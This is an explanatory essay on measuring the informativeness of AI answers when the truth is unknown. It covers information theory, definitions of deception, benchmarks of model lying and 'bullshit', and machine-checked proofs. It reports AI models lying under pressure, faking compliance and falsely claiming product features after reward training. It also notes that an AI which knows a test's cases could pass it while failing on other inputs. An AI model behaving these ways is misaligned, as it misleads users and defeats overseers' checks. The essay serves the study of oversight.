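# Judging whether an AI's messages are informative when the truth is unknown

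## What does it mean for an AI's message to be informative?

An AI's message is informative when it is evidence about some fact. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, measures how much uncertainty about that fact the message removes. People increasingly ask questions of AI systems that know more than they do, and they want to distinguish systems whose answers track the facts from those whose answers only sound right. But applying the measure requires knowing the facts, and the people who train and audit AI systems, their overseers, often don't know them.

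Suppose a homeowner draws a plan for a wooden deck and asks an AI whether the deck will hold thirty guests. The world state, S, is whether the design is safe. The message, M, is the AI's answer, "safe" or "unsafe". The homeowner is the receiver, the person whose beliefs the message changes.

One answer isn't enough to tell whether M is informative about S. If an AI answers "safe" to every drawing, its answer gives a homeowner no information about their deck, even if the deck would hold, because the homeowner could have predicted that answer before asking. The philosophers Fallis and Lewis likewise argue in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that what any signal conveys depends on the sender's full strategy, including what the sender would have sent in every other possible state.

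### Counting bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If p(s) is the probability of each possible state s, then

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

and the unit is the bit. When half of all deck designs are safe, H(S) is exactly 1 bit. When 95% are safe it is only 0.286 bits, since there is less left to find out.

The conditional entropy H(S|M) is the average uncertainty that remains once the answer is in. Mutual information is the difference:

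I(S;M) = H(S) − H(S|M)

It is zero exactly when S and M are independent, meaning that the probability of each answer does not depend on the design.

Suppose half the designs are safe and the AI answers correctly 80% of the time, for safe and unsafe designs alike. Either answer then has an 80% chance of being correct. This reduces the receiver's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, so the answer carries 0.278 bits of information. The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of information, because a coin toss would be right half the time and carry none. The receiver also can't tell which answers are wrong.

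Now suppose the AI is always wrong, calling every safe design "unsafe" and every unsafe one "safe". Anyone who knows this habit can work out S from M with certainty, so H(S|M) is zero and I(S;M) is one bit, the maximum here. The formula uses only how often states and messages occur together, not what the words mean, so swapping the two words or replacing both with a private code doesn't change the result. Mutual information measures how much a reader who knows the sender's habits exactly could learn, and a homeowner who takes "safe" to mean safe doesn't know those habits.

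One theorem about mutual information will matter repeatedly. If someone produces Y from X without any further access to S, then

I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;X)

This is the data processing inequality. If the homeowner's brother-in-law passes on the AI's answer by telephone and gets it backwards one time in ten, the relayed answer is right 74% of the time and carries 0.173 bits, down from 0.278. No summarising, rewording or analysis of the AI's answer can raise the figure above 0.278. The brother-in-law can exceed that limit only by looking at the beams himself, which gives him his own access to S.

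### What the receiver gets

To bring the actual reader in, let q(s) be the probability that the receiver gives to the true state before the message, and q(s|m) the probability afterwards. The receiver-relative measure is the expected value of

log₂ q(s|m) − log₂ q(s)

taken over states and messages as they really occur. It is positive when messages on average move the receiver's probabilities towards the truth, and negative when they move them away. (The logarithm of the probability given to what turns out true is one of the standard scoring rules for forecasts.)

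Suppose the homeowner initially gives "safe" a 50% probability and believes the AI is right 90% of the time, so the answer "safe" raises that probability to 90%. The homeowner then gains log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits if the answer is correct, but the change is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits if it is wrong. With the AI that is right 80% of the time, the homeowner gains an average of 0.214 bits per answer. With the AI that is always wrong, the homeowner loses 2.32 bits on every answer, even though the AI's answers have the maximum mutual information with S.

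The same arithmetic for a few more senders and readers, always with half the designs safe:

| Sender | Mutual information | Gain, reader trusts at 90% | Gain, reader trusts at 99% | Gain, reader reverses the answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 | 0.848 | 0.986 | −2.32 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.278 | 0.214 | −0.340 | −1.69 |
| Coin toss | 0 | −0.737 | −2.33 | −0.737 |
| Always wrong | 1 | −2.32 | −5.64 | 0.848 |

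In the second row, the sender is unchanged and still fairly reliable, but a reader who trusts it at 99% ends up worse off than if they had never asked. When a reader's starting belief matches the real base rate, the gain equals I(S;M) minus a penalty for misjudging how reliable the messages are. For an 80% source, that penalty is 0.064 bits if the reader trusts it at 90% and zero if they trust it at 80%.

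The condition about the starting belief matters. Suppose 90% of designs are safe, but a homeowner starts out believing that only 50% are. An AI that answers "safe" to everything, and so moves the homeowner to 90%, produces an average gain of 0.531 bits with zero mutual information. It has corrected the homeowner's idea of the base rate without distinguishing one deck from another. Neither number can replace the other, because mutual information measures how much information the messages make available and the receiver-relative measure is how much a particular reader's beliefs improve.

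These bits can also be interpreted as the rate at which a gambler's money can grow. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) considered a gambler who receives tips over a communication channel and bets at fair odds. He proved that the maximum exponential growth rate of the gambler's capital equals the rate at which the channel transmits information. If the bets are even-money and the tips are right 80% of the time, the best plan is to put 80% of one's capital on the tipped outcome and 20% on the other, which grows the capital by about 21% per bet in the long run. Splitting it 90 to 10 grows it by about 16% per bet. If the tips are always wrong, the 90 to 10 split loses 80% of the remaining capital on every bet.

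Researchers have already used a similar measure as a training objective. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had a language model write out its reasoning about a question, then removed the question and made the model predict the answer from the reasoning alone. The reward was the log-probability the model gave the known correct answer after this reasoning, minus the log-probability that a frozen copy from before this training gave the same answer after its own reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 57.1%.

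The reader in this set-up is the same model as the writer and learns along with it, so a higher reward could come from better reasoning, a better reader, or a code that only the two share. Viteri and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning to other models and found that it remained informative for Mistral, Phi and even the much weaker GPT-2. This is fairly strong evidence against a private code. However, the reward required a known correct answer for every question.

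### Informing and deceiving

Informative and deceptive AIs both change someone's beliefs by sending a message, but they differ in how the changed belief relates to S. The sign of the receiver-relative measure captures much of this difference. A related measure, belief misalignment, scores deception by how far the listener's beliefs end up from the true state.

When there are more than two states, it is easy to misjudge whether a message moves someone toward the truth or away from it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms counted a signal as misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. Fallis and Lewis object with an example in which a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and see no ball, so your probabilities go from a third each to a half, a half and zero. One false state has become more probable,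 so on Skyrms's definition you have received misinformation. But you have plainly learned something, and on the logarithmic measure you have gained 0.585 bits.

Fallis and Lewis propose instead that a signal misleads when it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate. Epistemologists still disagree about how to measure accuracy, and Fallis and Lewis don't take a side, but they point out that all the proposed measures give the same result for the cups. On the logarithmic measure, a signal misleads exactly when it lowers the probability the receiver assigns to the true state. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez raises the related objection that the accounts of Skyrms and similar theorists count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

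A sender can mislead someone by accident, without deceiving them. An AI that is right 80% of the time misleads its users the other 20% of the time, but it may not be deceiving anyone. The traditional analysis of deception rules out accidents by requiring an intention to cause a false belief. Biologists want their definition to cover animals such as fireflies, so they usually require instead that the sender benefits.

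Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors proposed a causal version of the traditional analysis of deception for AI systems. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates and uses it. In this version, to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one does not hold. Specifically, a sender deceives a target about a proposition if the sender intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief about the proposition, and the sender does not believe the proposition.

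The definition refers only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome was its reason for making a choice, so it would have been willing to choose something else if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

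In their example, one army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak army. A weak army would rather retreat, but cares more about not being attacked. In equilibrium, the army always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. When the army is weak, all the conditions hold: the opponent acts as if the army were strong, the army knows it is weak, and it would have retreated if the opponent were going to hold back either way.

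An army that always defends sends the same message whether it is strong or weak, so the mutual information is zero bits, and an opponent who was 90% confident that the army was strong remains 90% confident. On the account that Fallis and Lewis defend, the signal does not mislead, and the weak army only keeps its opponent uninformed. They compare the opponent's belief with what it was before the signal, whereas the causal definition counts this as deception because it compares the army's policy with an honest one, under which a weak army would have retreated and revealed its weakness. An overseer who looks only for messages that make beliefs worse will miss cases like this.

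A sender can also deceive in particular cases and still be highly informative on average. In a second game from Sahbane and colleagues, the sender sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the target has to bet on it. One time in ten, the sender profits if the target makes a particular wrong bet, and a deceptive sender then reports that wrong number. Its reports still carry 1.116 of the 1.585 bits available, and the target's best strategy is still to follow them.

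Forbidding influence does not get rid of deception either. Sahbane and colleagues trained a sender with the causal path from its message to the target's decision removed. It learned the honest policy in the war game, but it learned nothing in the number game, where it could earn reward only by informing the target. A finer method checked each candidate policy against the definition of deception and rejected those that met it. This method found the best honest policy in both games. These are toy games in which the program could check every possible state, so they prove very little about larger systems, but they show that informing and deceiving both depend on the message affecting the target's decision.

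### Truthful, honest and informative

The causal definition mentions what the sender believes, and this brings in a third quantity between the world and the message. Write B for the AI's belief about S. The order is then

S → B → M

The world shapes an AI's beliefs, which in turn shape its messages. Whether AI systems have beliefs at all is contentious. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) avoid this dispute by representing an AI's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, which requires no claim about minds or consciousness.

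In their terms an answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it names the value that the agent considers most probable given what it has observed. Truthfulness relates M to S, honesty relates M to B. They illustrate the gap with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate, repeats their call, and is wrong on the occasion when they are. He was honest, and nobody in his position could have done better. Another referee believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, when in fact their calls are perfect, and overrules a correct one. He is honest as well, and his call is also false. (The linesmen's calls carried everything there was to know about the offside. The referee misread the source, as the homeowner did with the always-wrong AI.)

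Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the two notions coincide for an agent whose observations identify the true state and whose capability exceeds some threshold. Its best guesses are then always right, so its honest answers are true and M carries all of H(S).

The data processing inequality implies that if an AI's message M depends on the truth S only through the AI's beliefs B, then I(S;M) ≤ I(S;B), so an honest AI can be no more informative than its beliefs are. Training a poorly informed AI to be honest does not make it well informed. A dishonest AI can be just as informative by this measure as an honest one, since a message that reliably states the opposite of the AI's belief has the same mutual information with S as one that states the belief.

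An honest AI can also fall well short of the limit, because a best guess leaves out how confident the AI is in it. Suppose the AI's confidence is well calibrated, at 99% for half of the deck designs and 61% for the other half. Its best guesses are right 80% of the time and carry 0.278 bits, while its beliefs carry 0.477 bits. Reporting the probabilities would convey all 0.477 bits. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that one can also read a question as a request for probabilities, and that the definition of honesty would then have to change.

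When one answer is right far more often than the other, an AI that reports only the likelier answer can leave out everything it knows about a particular case. Suppose 95% of deck designs are safe, and a worrying drawing can lower the AI's confidence in "safe" to 60%, but no drawing lowers it below 50%. The AI will honestly answer "safe" every time. That answer is true for 95% of designs but gives no information about which decks will collapse.

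## Why can informativeness not be computed without the true state?

Both measures of informativeness have the true state inside the formula, so an overseer who has only the messages can't compute either.

Suppose a town's building office shows an AI 100 deck designs. The AI calls 90 of them safe and flags 10 as unsafe. The overseer knows from past collapses that 10 designs in every 100 are unsafe, but can't tell which ones from the drawings. In world A, the 10 flagged designs are the 10 unsafe ones, and the messages carry 0.469 bits per design, which is all the uncertainty there was. In world B, one of the flagged designs and nine of the 90 that the AI called safe are unsafe. The unsafe rate is then 10% in both groups, so the messages carry 0 bits. The overseer has the same drawings, the same answers and the same base rate in both worlds.

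There are other worlds that look the same from the overseer's desk:

| Unsafe designs among the 10 flagged | Correct answers | Mutual information, bits per design |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (world A) | 100% | 0.469 |
| 8 | 96% | 0.258 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.090 |
| 1 (world B) | 82% | 0 |
| 0 | 80% | 0.016 |

The last row is slightly above zero because a flag there guarantees that the deck is safe. An overseer who knows how many designs are unsafe and how many the AI flagged can conclude only that the figure is between 0 and 0.469.

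Observing how readers' beliefs change doesn't show whether the AI's answers are informative either. Suppose a homeowner is 90% confident that a design is safe, then assigns 99% probability to whatever the AI answers. The homeowner's beliefs move by the same amounts in worlds A and B, but the homeowner gains an average of 0.454 bits per answer in A and loses an average of 0.739 in B.

If the overseer loads one flagged deck with sandbags and it holds, that rules out world A. But the sandbags give the overseer access to S, which the messages did not, and another ten thousand messages would leave the two worlds as hard to tell apart as before. (Even with known cases to hand, estimating mutual information from a limited sample has its own statistical limits.)

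### The overseer's judgement as a stand-in

The overseer's obvious option is to judge each design personally and check whether the AI agrees. The overseer can observe both this judgement, J, and the AI's messages, M, and so can compute I(J;M), the information that the messages carry about J.

An AI that simply repeats J gets the highest possible score, and it tells the overseer nothing. What the AI should supply is information about S beyond what the overseer's own judgement already contains:

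I(S;M|J) = H(S|J) − H(S|J,M)

This is the uncertainty that remains after the overseer's judgement, minus the uncertainty that remains after the judgement and the AI's answer together. Suppose half of all designs are safe and the overseer judges 80% of them correctly, whether safe or unsafe. Then H(S|J) is 0.722 bits, and that is the most any AI could add. Here is how three AIs would do:

| AI | Agrees with overseer | I(J;M) | I(S;M) | I(S;M\|J) |
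|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the overseer's judgement | 100% | 1 | 0.278 | 0 |
| Always right | 80% | 0.278 | 1 | 0.722 |
| Repeats the judgement but reverses it at random one time in five | 80% | 0.278 | 0.096 | 0 |

The AI that is always right would correct all of the overseer's mistakes, while the AI with random reversals adds only noise. Yet both agree with the overseer 80% of the time, whether the verdict is safe or unsafe, so no statistic computed from J and M can distinguish them. Scoring by agreement also ranks both below the AI that copies the overseer, and this problem gets worse when J becomes the reward in training.

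A homeowner who has never spoken to the overseer gets 0.278 bits of information from the copying AI, the same as from asking the overseer directly. But the AI is useless to the overseer, whose judgement it copies and who is trying to find out whether it knows anything.

### Experiments in which the facts are known

Researchers can measure informativeness directly when they have set the true state themselves. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations between two language models, a speaker and a listener, where only the speaker is given a list of facts. In one task, the speaker is a seller who wants a buyer to view a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighbourhood.

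Write the facts as a list φ of ones and zeros. In the order big, garage, quiet, basement, backyard, this house is (0, 1, 0, 1, 0). Let b₀ be the listener's beliefs about the five features before the speaker says anything, and bₜ the beliefs after the speaker's turn number t, as estimated by another language model. With n turns in all, the first measure, deceptive regret, is

(1/n) Σₜ ‖bₜ − bₜ₋₁‖₁

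where the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over the features. It measures how far the listener's beliefs moved. The second measure, belief misalignment, is

(1/n) ( ‖φ − bₙ‖₁ − ‖φ − b₀‖₁ )

which measures how much further from the truth the beliefs ended up than they began.

Suppose a buyer starts out believing that the house has none of the five features, and is wrong about two. If the seller mentions the garage in one turn and the basement in the next, and the buyer believes both claims, the deceptive regret is 1 and the belief misalignment is −1. If the seller instead claims that the house is big and then that the neighbourhood is quiet, the deceptive regret is also 1, but the belief misalignment is +1. Only belief misalignment, whose formula contains φ, distinguishes the two cases.

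The other three tasks give the speaker different reasons to distort the truth. A nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to adopt habits that raise energy, knowing that exercise helps and that cutting out all carbohydrates doesn't. A charity worker asks for a donation, knowing that only 65% of the money goes directly to helping children, compared with more than 80% at competing charities. In the last task, a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal, two agents divide books, hats and balls, and neither knows what the items are worth to the other.

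To see which measure best matches what people mean by deception, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 annotators rate 60 of these dialogues, 15 from each task, on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.788 for belief misalignment and 0.738 for deceptive regret. Three simpler measures, in which a judge model assessed the speaker's statements one at a time, had correlations between 0.584 and 0.672.

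Deceptive regret does nearly as well without φ in its formula, but this doesn't show that an overseer could manage without knowing the truth.

With only 60 dialogues, the gap between 0.738 and 0.788 is well within sampling error, and the human ratings are themselves judgements. A large shift in the listener's beliefs would be a good sign with a good teacher, but here it was often a bad one, because the speakers had reasons to mislead and some in the wider dataset were told to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues note that deceptive regret can be high even when a listener who starts out badly wrong is getting closer to the truth.

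Belief misalignment can also favour a listener who trusts too much. If a seller's claims about garages are right 80% of the time, a buyer who moves to 80% confidence ends up an average distance of 0.32 from the truth, while a buyer who treats every claim as certain ends up only 0.20 away. The logarithmic measure penalises the second buyer without limit. The belief misalignment formula gives negative values to speakers who inform, but the published scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they are better for comparing speakers than for deciding whether any one of them misled the listener.

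Abdulhai and colleagues then used belief misalignment as a training signal in the house-selling task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning over whole conversations, penalising the seller when the buyer's beliefs ended up further from the facts. The trained seller's misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model and 0.42 for the model before any tuning. Asking for honesty worked less reliably. A much larger Llama model scored 0.75 when its prompt told it to be truthful.

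The trained seller's task reward was 0.40, against 0.53 for the instruction-tuned version. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice, and the scores vary a lot between dialogues. But one would expect a seller who informs to lose some reward. The researchers made sure that the house never fully matched what the buyer wanted, so a well-informed buyer should sometimes stay at home.

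For every metric, the judge model had access to the true facts. This was possible because the experimenters had written the facts for the simulated tasks. If their list had wrongly said that the house had no basement, a seller who truthfully mentioned the basement would have moved the buyer's beliefs away from the list, and the training would have penalised the seller for it.

### A procedure that stands for the truth

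Outside a simulation, somebody has to supply the list. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) describe how a society might do this. They propose holding AI systems to a standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI should have been able to recognise as such. Under their proposal, a procedure called the *ground truth process* decides whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false.

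The evaluators could be a small panel of experts, a decentralised crowd such as Wikipedia's contributors or traders in a prediction market, or AI systems working with people. For a claim about the weather on a day next year, they could look up the usual weather and compare probabilities. On questions where informed people disagree, such as how minimum wages affect unemployment, they could penalise confident answers and allow tentative ones. Evans and colleagues want many verdicts to stay provisional, and they suggest checking most statements with methods that take few resources and investigating only a few thoroughly.

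Despite its name, the process produces a judgement (J in the notation used here), although a much better one than a single official with a stack of drawings could make. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that "every mechanism we can specify would make errors."

This leads to a regress. To find out how often the process is wrong, someone has to compare its verdicts with the truth or with those of a better process, and then find out how often the better process is wrong. In practice, people stop at some point and treat the verdicts of a fallible procedure as true, as a legal system does with its highest court.

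Stopping there can still be reasonable. If better evaluators raise the accuracy of J from 80% to 95% in the deck example, H(S|J) falls from 0.722 to 0.286 bits, which leaves much less room for undetected errors. But the overseer can't verify the 95% accuracy without knowing S.

The regress matters most when the AI knows more than the evaluators. In 2021, Evans and colleagues wrote that a group of human experts would still outperform AI on almost all questions, though they expected that to change. They compare the extreme case of this gap in knowledge to a hunter-gatherer evaluating the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Evaluators who can't verify a claim must either penalise the AI for making it, which deprives users of what the AI knows, or assume the claim is true, which lets the AI lie freely.

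The building office faces the same choice if its inspectors see nothing wrong with the ten flagged designs. If the office overrules the AI in world A, it approves ten decks that will collapse. If it defers to the AI in world B, it rejects nine sound decks and approves nine dangerous ones. The inspectors' verdicts are the same in both worlds, so the office can't use them to tell which policy is better.

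### The AI's own beliefs as the reference

Another response is to compare the AI's messages with its beliefs instead of with S. If an AI knows more than its overseer and says what it believes, its messages should be informative, and checking this seems to require no knowledge of decks.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. One prompt pressures the model to say something false about it. Other prompts ask about the proposition neutrally three times, with two more indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. The model lies when its statement under pressure contradicts that belief.

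Lying was common across 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63% of examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Ren and colleagues scored accuracy separately, by comparing the models' beliefs with known answers. Among 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.873) while honesty tended to fall (−0.599), so a more accurate model is evidently not always more honest.

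The honesty score is one minus the proportion of lies, and a model that evades the question or has no consistent belief doesn't count as lying. A model that evaded every question would therefore get a perfect honesty score without conveying any information.

In later results, the honesty score varies widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for Code World Model, the system it assesses, and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports raising Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2% by adjusting the model's internal activations as it wrote. But this steering gives the model no new facts about the world, so the model is no better informed than before.

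It's also unclear how well a MASK score reflects a model's honesty in other settings. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared nine models' lying rates on MASK with how often they faked compliance with a request, and found no significant correlation (−0.27). Nine models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result doesn't support treating lying and faked compliance as one trait.

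Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, use a different comparison between beliefs and claims. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom bullshit is speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. Let p be the probability the model gives to a statement, read from the probabilities it assigns to the options in a multiple-choice question, and let y be 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. Their *bullshit index* is

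BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 when claims follow beliefs closely and near 1 when they have nothing to do with each other. A consistent liar also scores near 0, since its claims depend on its beliefs in reverse, and the sign of r tells the two cases apart.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to each statement in one half of a set and 10% to each statement in the other half. If it asserts the first half and denies the second, the index is 0. If it also asserts half of the statements it considers improbable, the index rises to 0.42. The index does not depend on which statements are true. Liang and colleagues intend this, and they note that a model making an honest mistake scores low.

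They tested the index in a simulated shop, where an assistant helps customers choose products. The assistant's information showed that a product had the feature a customer had asked for, showed that it lacked the feature, or left this unknown. The index was 0.285 higher after models were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that evaluators rate highly. When the information showed that the feature was missing, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before this training and 67.9% afterwards.

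Because Liang and colleagues had set these conditions themselves, they could measure how closely the claims followed the facts given to the assistant. The association fell from 0.575 to 0.269 on a scale from 0 to 1. Converting their figures for Llama-3-8b into mutual information gives a fall from 0.474 to 0.109 bits, out of a possible 1.585. Here the bullshit index correctly indicated the problem without using the facts. But the assistant's beliefs came from an accurate product list, and Liang and colleagues found that the training had made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it. If the list had been wrong, a model that faithfully repeated it would still have had a low index.

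It is also hard to find out what an AI believes. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors for language models, notes that different beliefs can produce identical behaviour, and does not claim that any existing approach can verify them on its own. This is the two-worlds problem with the AI's belief B in place of the true state S. MASK treats the answers a model gives without pressure as its beliefs, so a model that tells the same falsehood with and without pressure counts as believing it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) separates how strongly a model reports being committed to its answer from how likely it reports the answer is to be correct. The distinction is useful, but the reported likelihood is also a message from the model.

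Even a perfect test of sincerity would not distinguish world A from world B. The AI could sincerely believe that the same 10 designs are unsafe in both worlds, and so pass the test in both, even though it is right about all 10 in world A and only one in world B. Its messages can carry no more information about the true state than its beliefs do, and a sincerity test does not measure that amount, I(S;B).

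Relying on such a test could even make the AI's beliefs worse. Evans and colleagues warn of "strategic delusion", where an AI may come to believe a falsehood because training rewards it for saying the falsehood and also requires it to be honest. A developer could also deliberately induce false beliefs that mislead users but cause few problems for the AI.

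## Are tasks beyond human ability always beyond human checking?

The comparison between worlds A and B assumed that the overseer can't find out which designs are unsafe. Many tasks that are too hard for people don't have this problem, because an answer can be much easier to check than to find.

A person can find the factors of 8,051 by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes until one divides it evenly, which first happens at the 23rd prime, 83. If an AI answers "83 × 97", a single multiplication confirms it. The difference in effort between finding factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. When a number of several hundred digits is the product of two large primes, no publicly known method can find them on ordinary computers in a reasonable time, but a phone can multiply them in an instant.

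A reader can check an AI's claim that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051 by multiplying them, without trusting the AI at all, whereas a reader told only "safe" has to decide how far to trust the AI. The factors are a *certificate*, which is material in a message that lets the receiver verify a claim with far less work than it took to find the answer. Where a certificate exists, the overseer's judgement J matches the true state S, so the overseer can score the AI against the truth even on a task that no person could do.

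### Proofs that a computer checks

Checking a long mathematical proof by hand can take experts years, even though a proof is meant to let others verify a theorem. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts. A formal proof avoids the need for hand checking by breaking the argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Barring a bug in the checker, if the code passes, the theorem follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

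On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also warned that some results without a Lean version could have problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, which would be about 156 of the 372 problems. Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third.

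The warning proved right within a day. A wrong sign had broken a construction on which two of the papers relied, as well as part of the reasoning in a third, and OpenAI took all three down, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. These 17 are about 2% of the release, but that figure is not an estimate of the error rate, because experts had barely begun to read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

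Errors can also spread from one result to another. One of the most prominent manuscripts claims that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the 62-page manuscript depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either one.

If a result has no Lean proof, a reader who can't follow the argument has to consider how often this model's proofs are wrong. Estimating that depends partly on results OpenAI hasn't published. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants it to also publish the ones the model failed to solve. Those failures don't matter for a result with a Lean proof, because they don't affect whether the proof is valid.

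### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

Lean checks the proof of whatever statement is in the code, but a person still has to decide whether that statement means what the paper claims. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If someone leaves out "greater than n" when translating it into code, then 3 and 5 satisfy the statement for every n. Lean will accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader may think that an open problem has been solved.

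In the best cases, this reading is quick. One of the October manuscripts takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spaced. The formal statement of that result is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. But on 10 October they noted that nobody had yet confirmed that all the formal statements in the release matched the original problems.

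A valid formal proof can accompany a paper without verifying the paper's argument. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion with a million-dollar prize, together with a formal proof in Lean. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but readers who assume Lean has verified the paper's argument are mistaken.

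Google DeepMind maintains a library of open problems written in Lean. According to Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the library relies on careful human review to catch mistranslations, with plans to use AlphaProof, the company's theorem-proving system, to help find them. So the overseer's fallible judgement is still needed, but it is much more likely to be right about nine lines than about 199 pages.

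A correct statement can also leave out the part of a claim that people care about. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing papers that the list's maintainer had missed. Formal proofs of all ten solutions would have passed a check, but the announcement would still have been false because the problems had already been solved.

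A certificate doesn't establish how a result came about or whether the theorem is worth having. OpenAI says that nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Sutherland advises treating that claim as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant, as reported in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one was formally verified.

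### The falling price of a certificate

Until recently, translating a research proof into Lean was slow, skilled work, so most proofs were not formalised. OpenAI reported taking about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. In September 2026 Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company said the same job took 30 hours. Quanta Magazine reports that experts accepted the September result, unlike Meta's attempt in May to formalise 26 textbooks, which was full of errors. Helfgott's proof has now passed formal verification too, 13 years after he announced it.

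Formalisation has also revealed errors that human checkers missed. While formalising a theorem whose proof is spread over tens of thousands of pages, the start-up Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, but the papers' referees had presumably missed them.

Without a formal proof, checking still takes a lot of work, and its conclusions can change. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After feedback from experts, the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct. One attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

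Outsiders sometimes can't check a proof because it hasn't been released. In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another prize problem, on the mathematical basis of particle physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders can judge the claim only from OpenAI's announcement.

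### Tests and experiments

People usually check a computer program by running it on test cases, which is weaker than a proof. Suppose an AI writes a program that calculates the loads on a deck, and the program is wrong for one design in 1,000. If it is tested on 1,000 randomly chosen designs, it has a 37% chance of passing every test. With 3,000 designs, the chance is 5%. If the AI knows which designs the tests use, it can write a program that passes every test and fails on other designs. The answers in the test file may also be wrong. A formal proof that the program meets its specification covers every possible input, but someone then has to check that the specification is what the homeowner needs.

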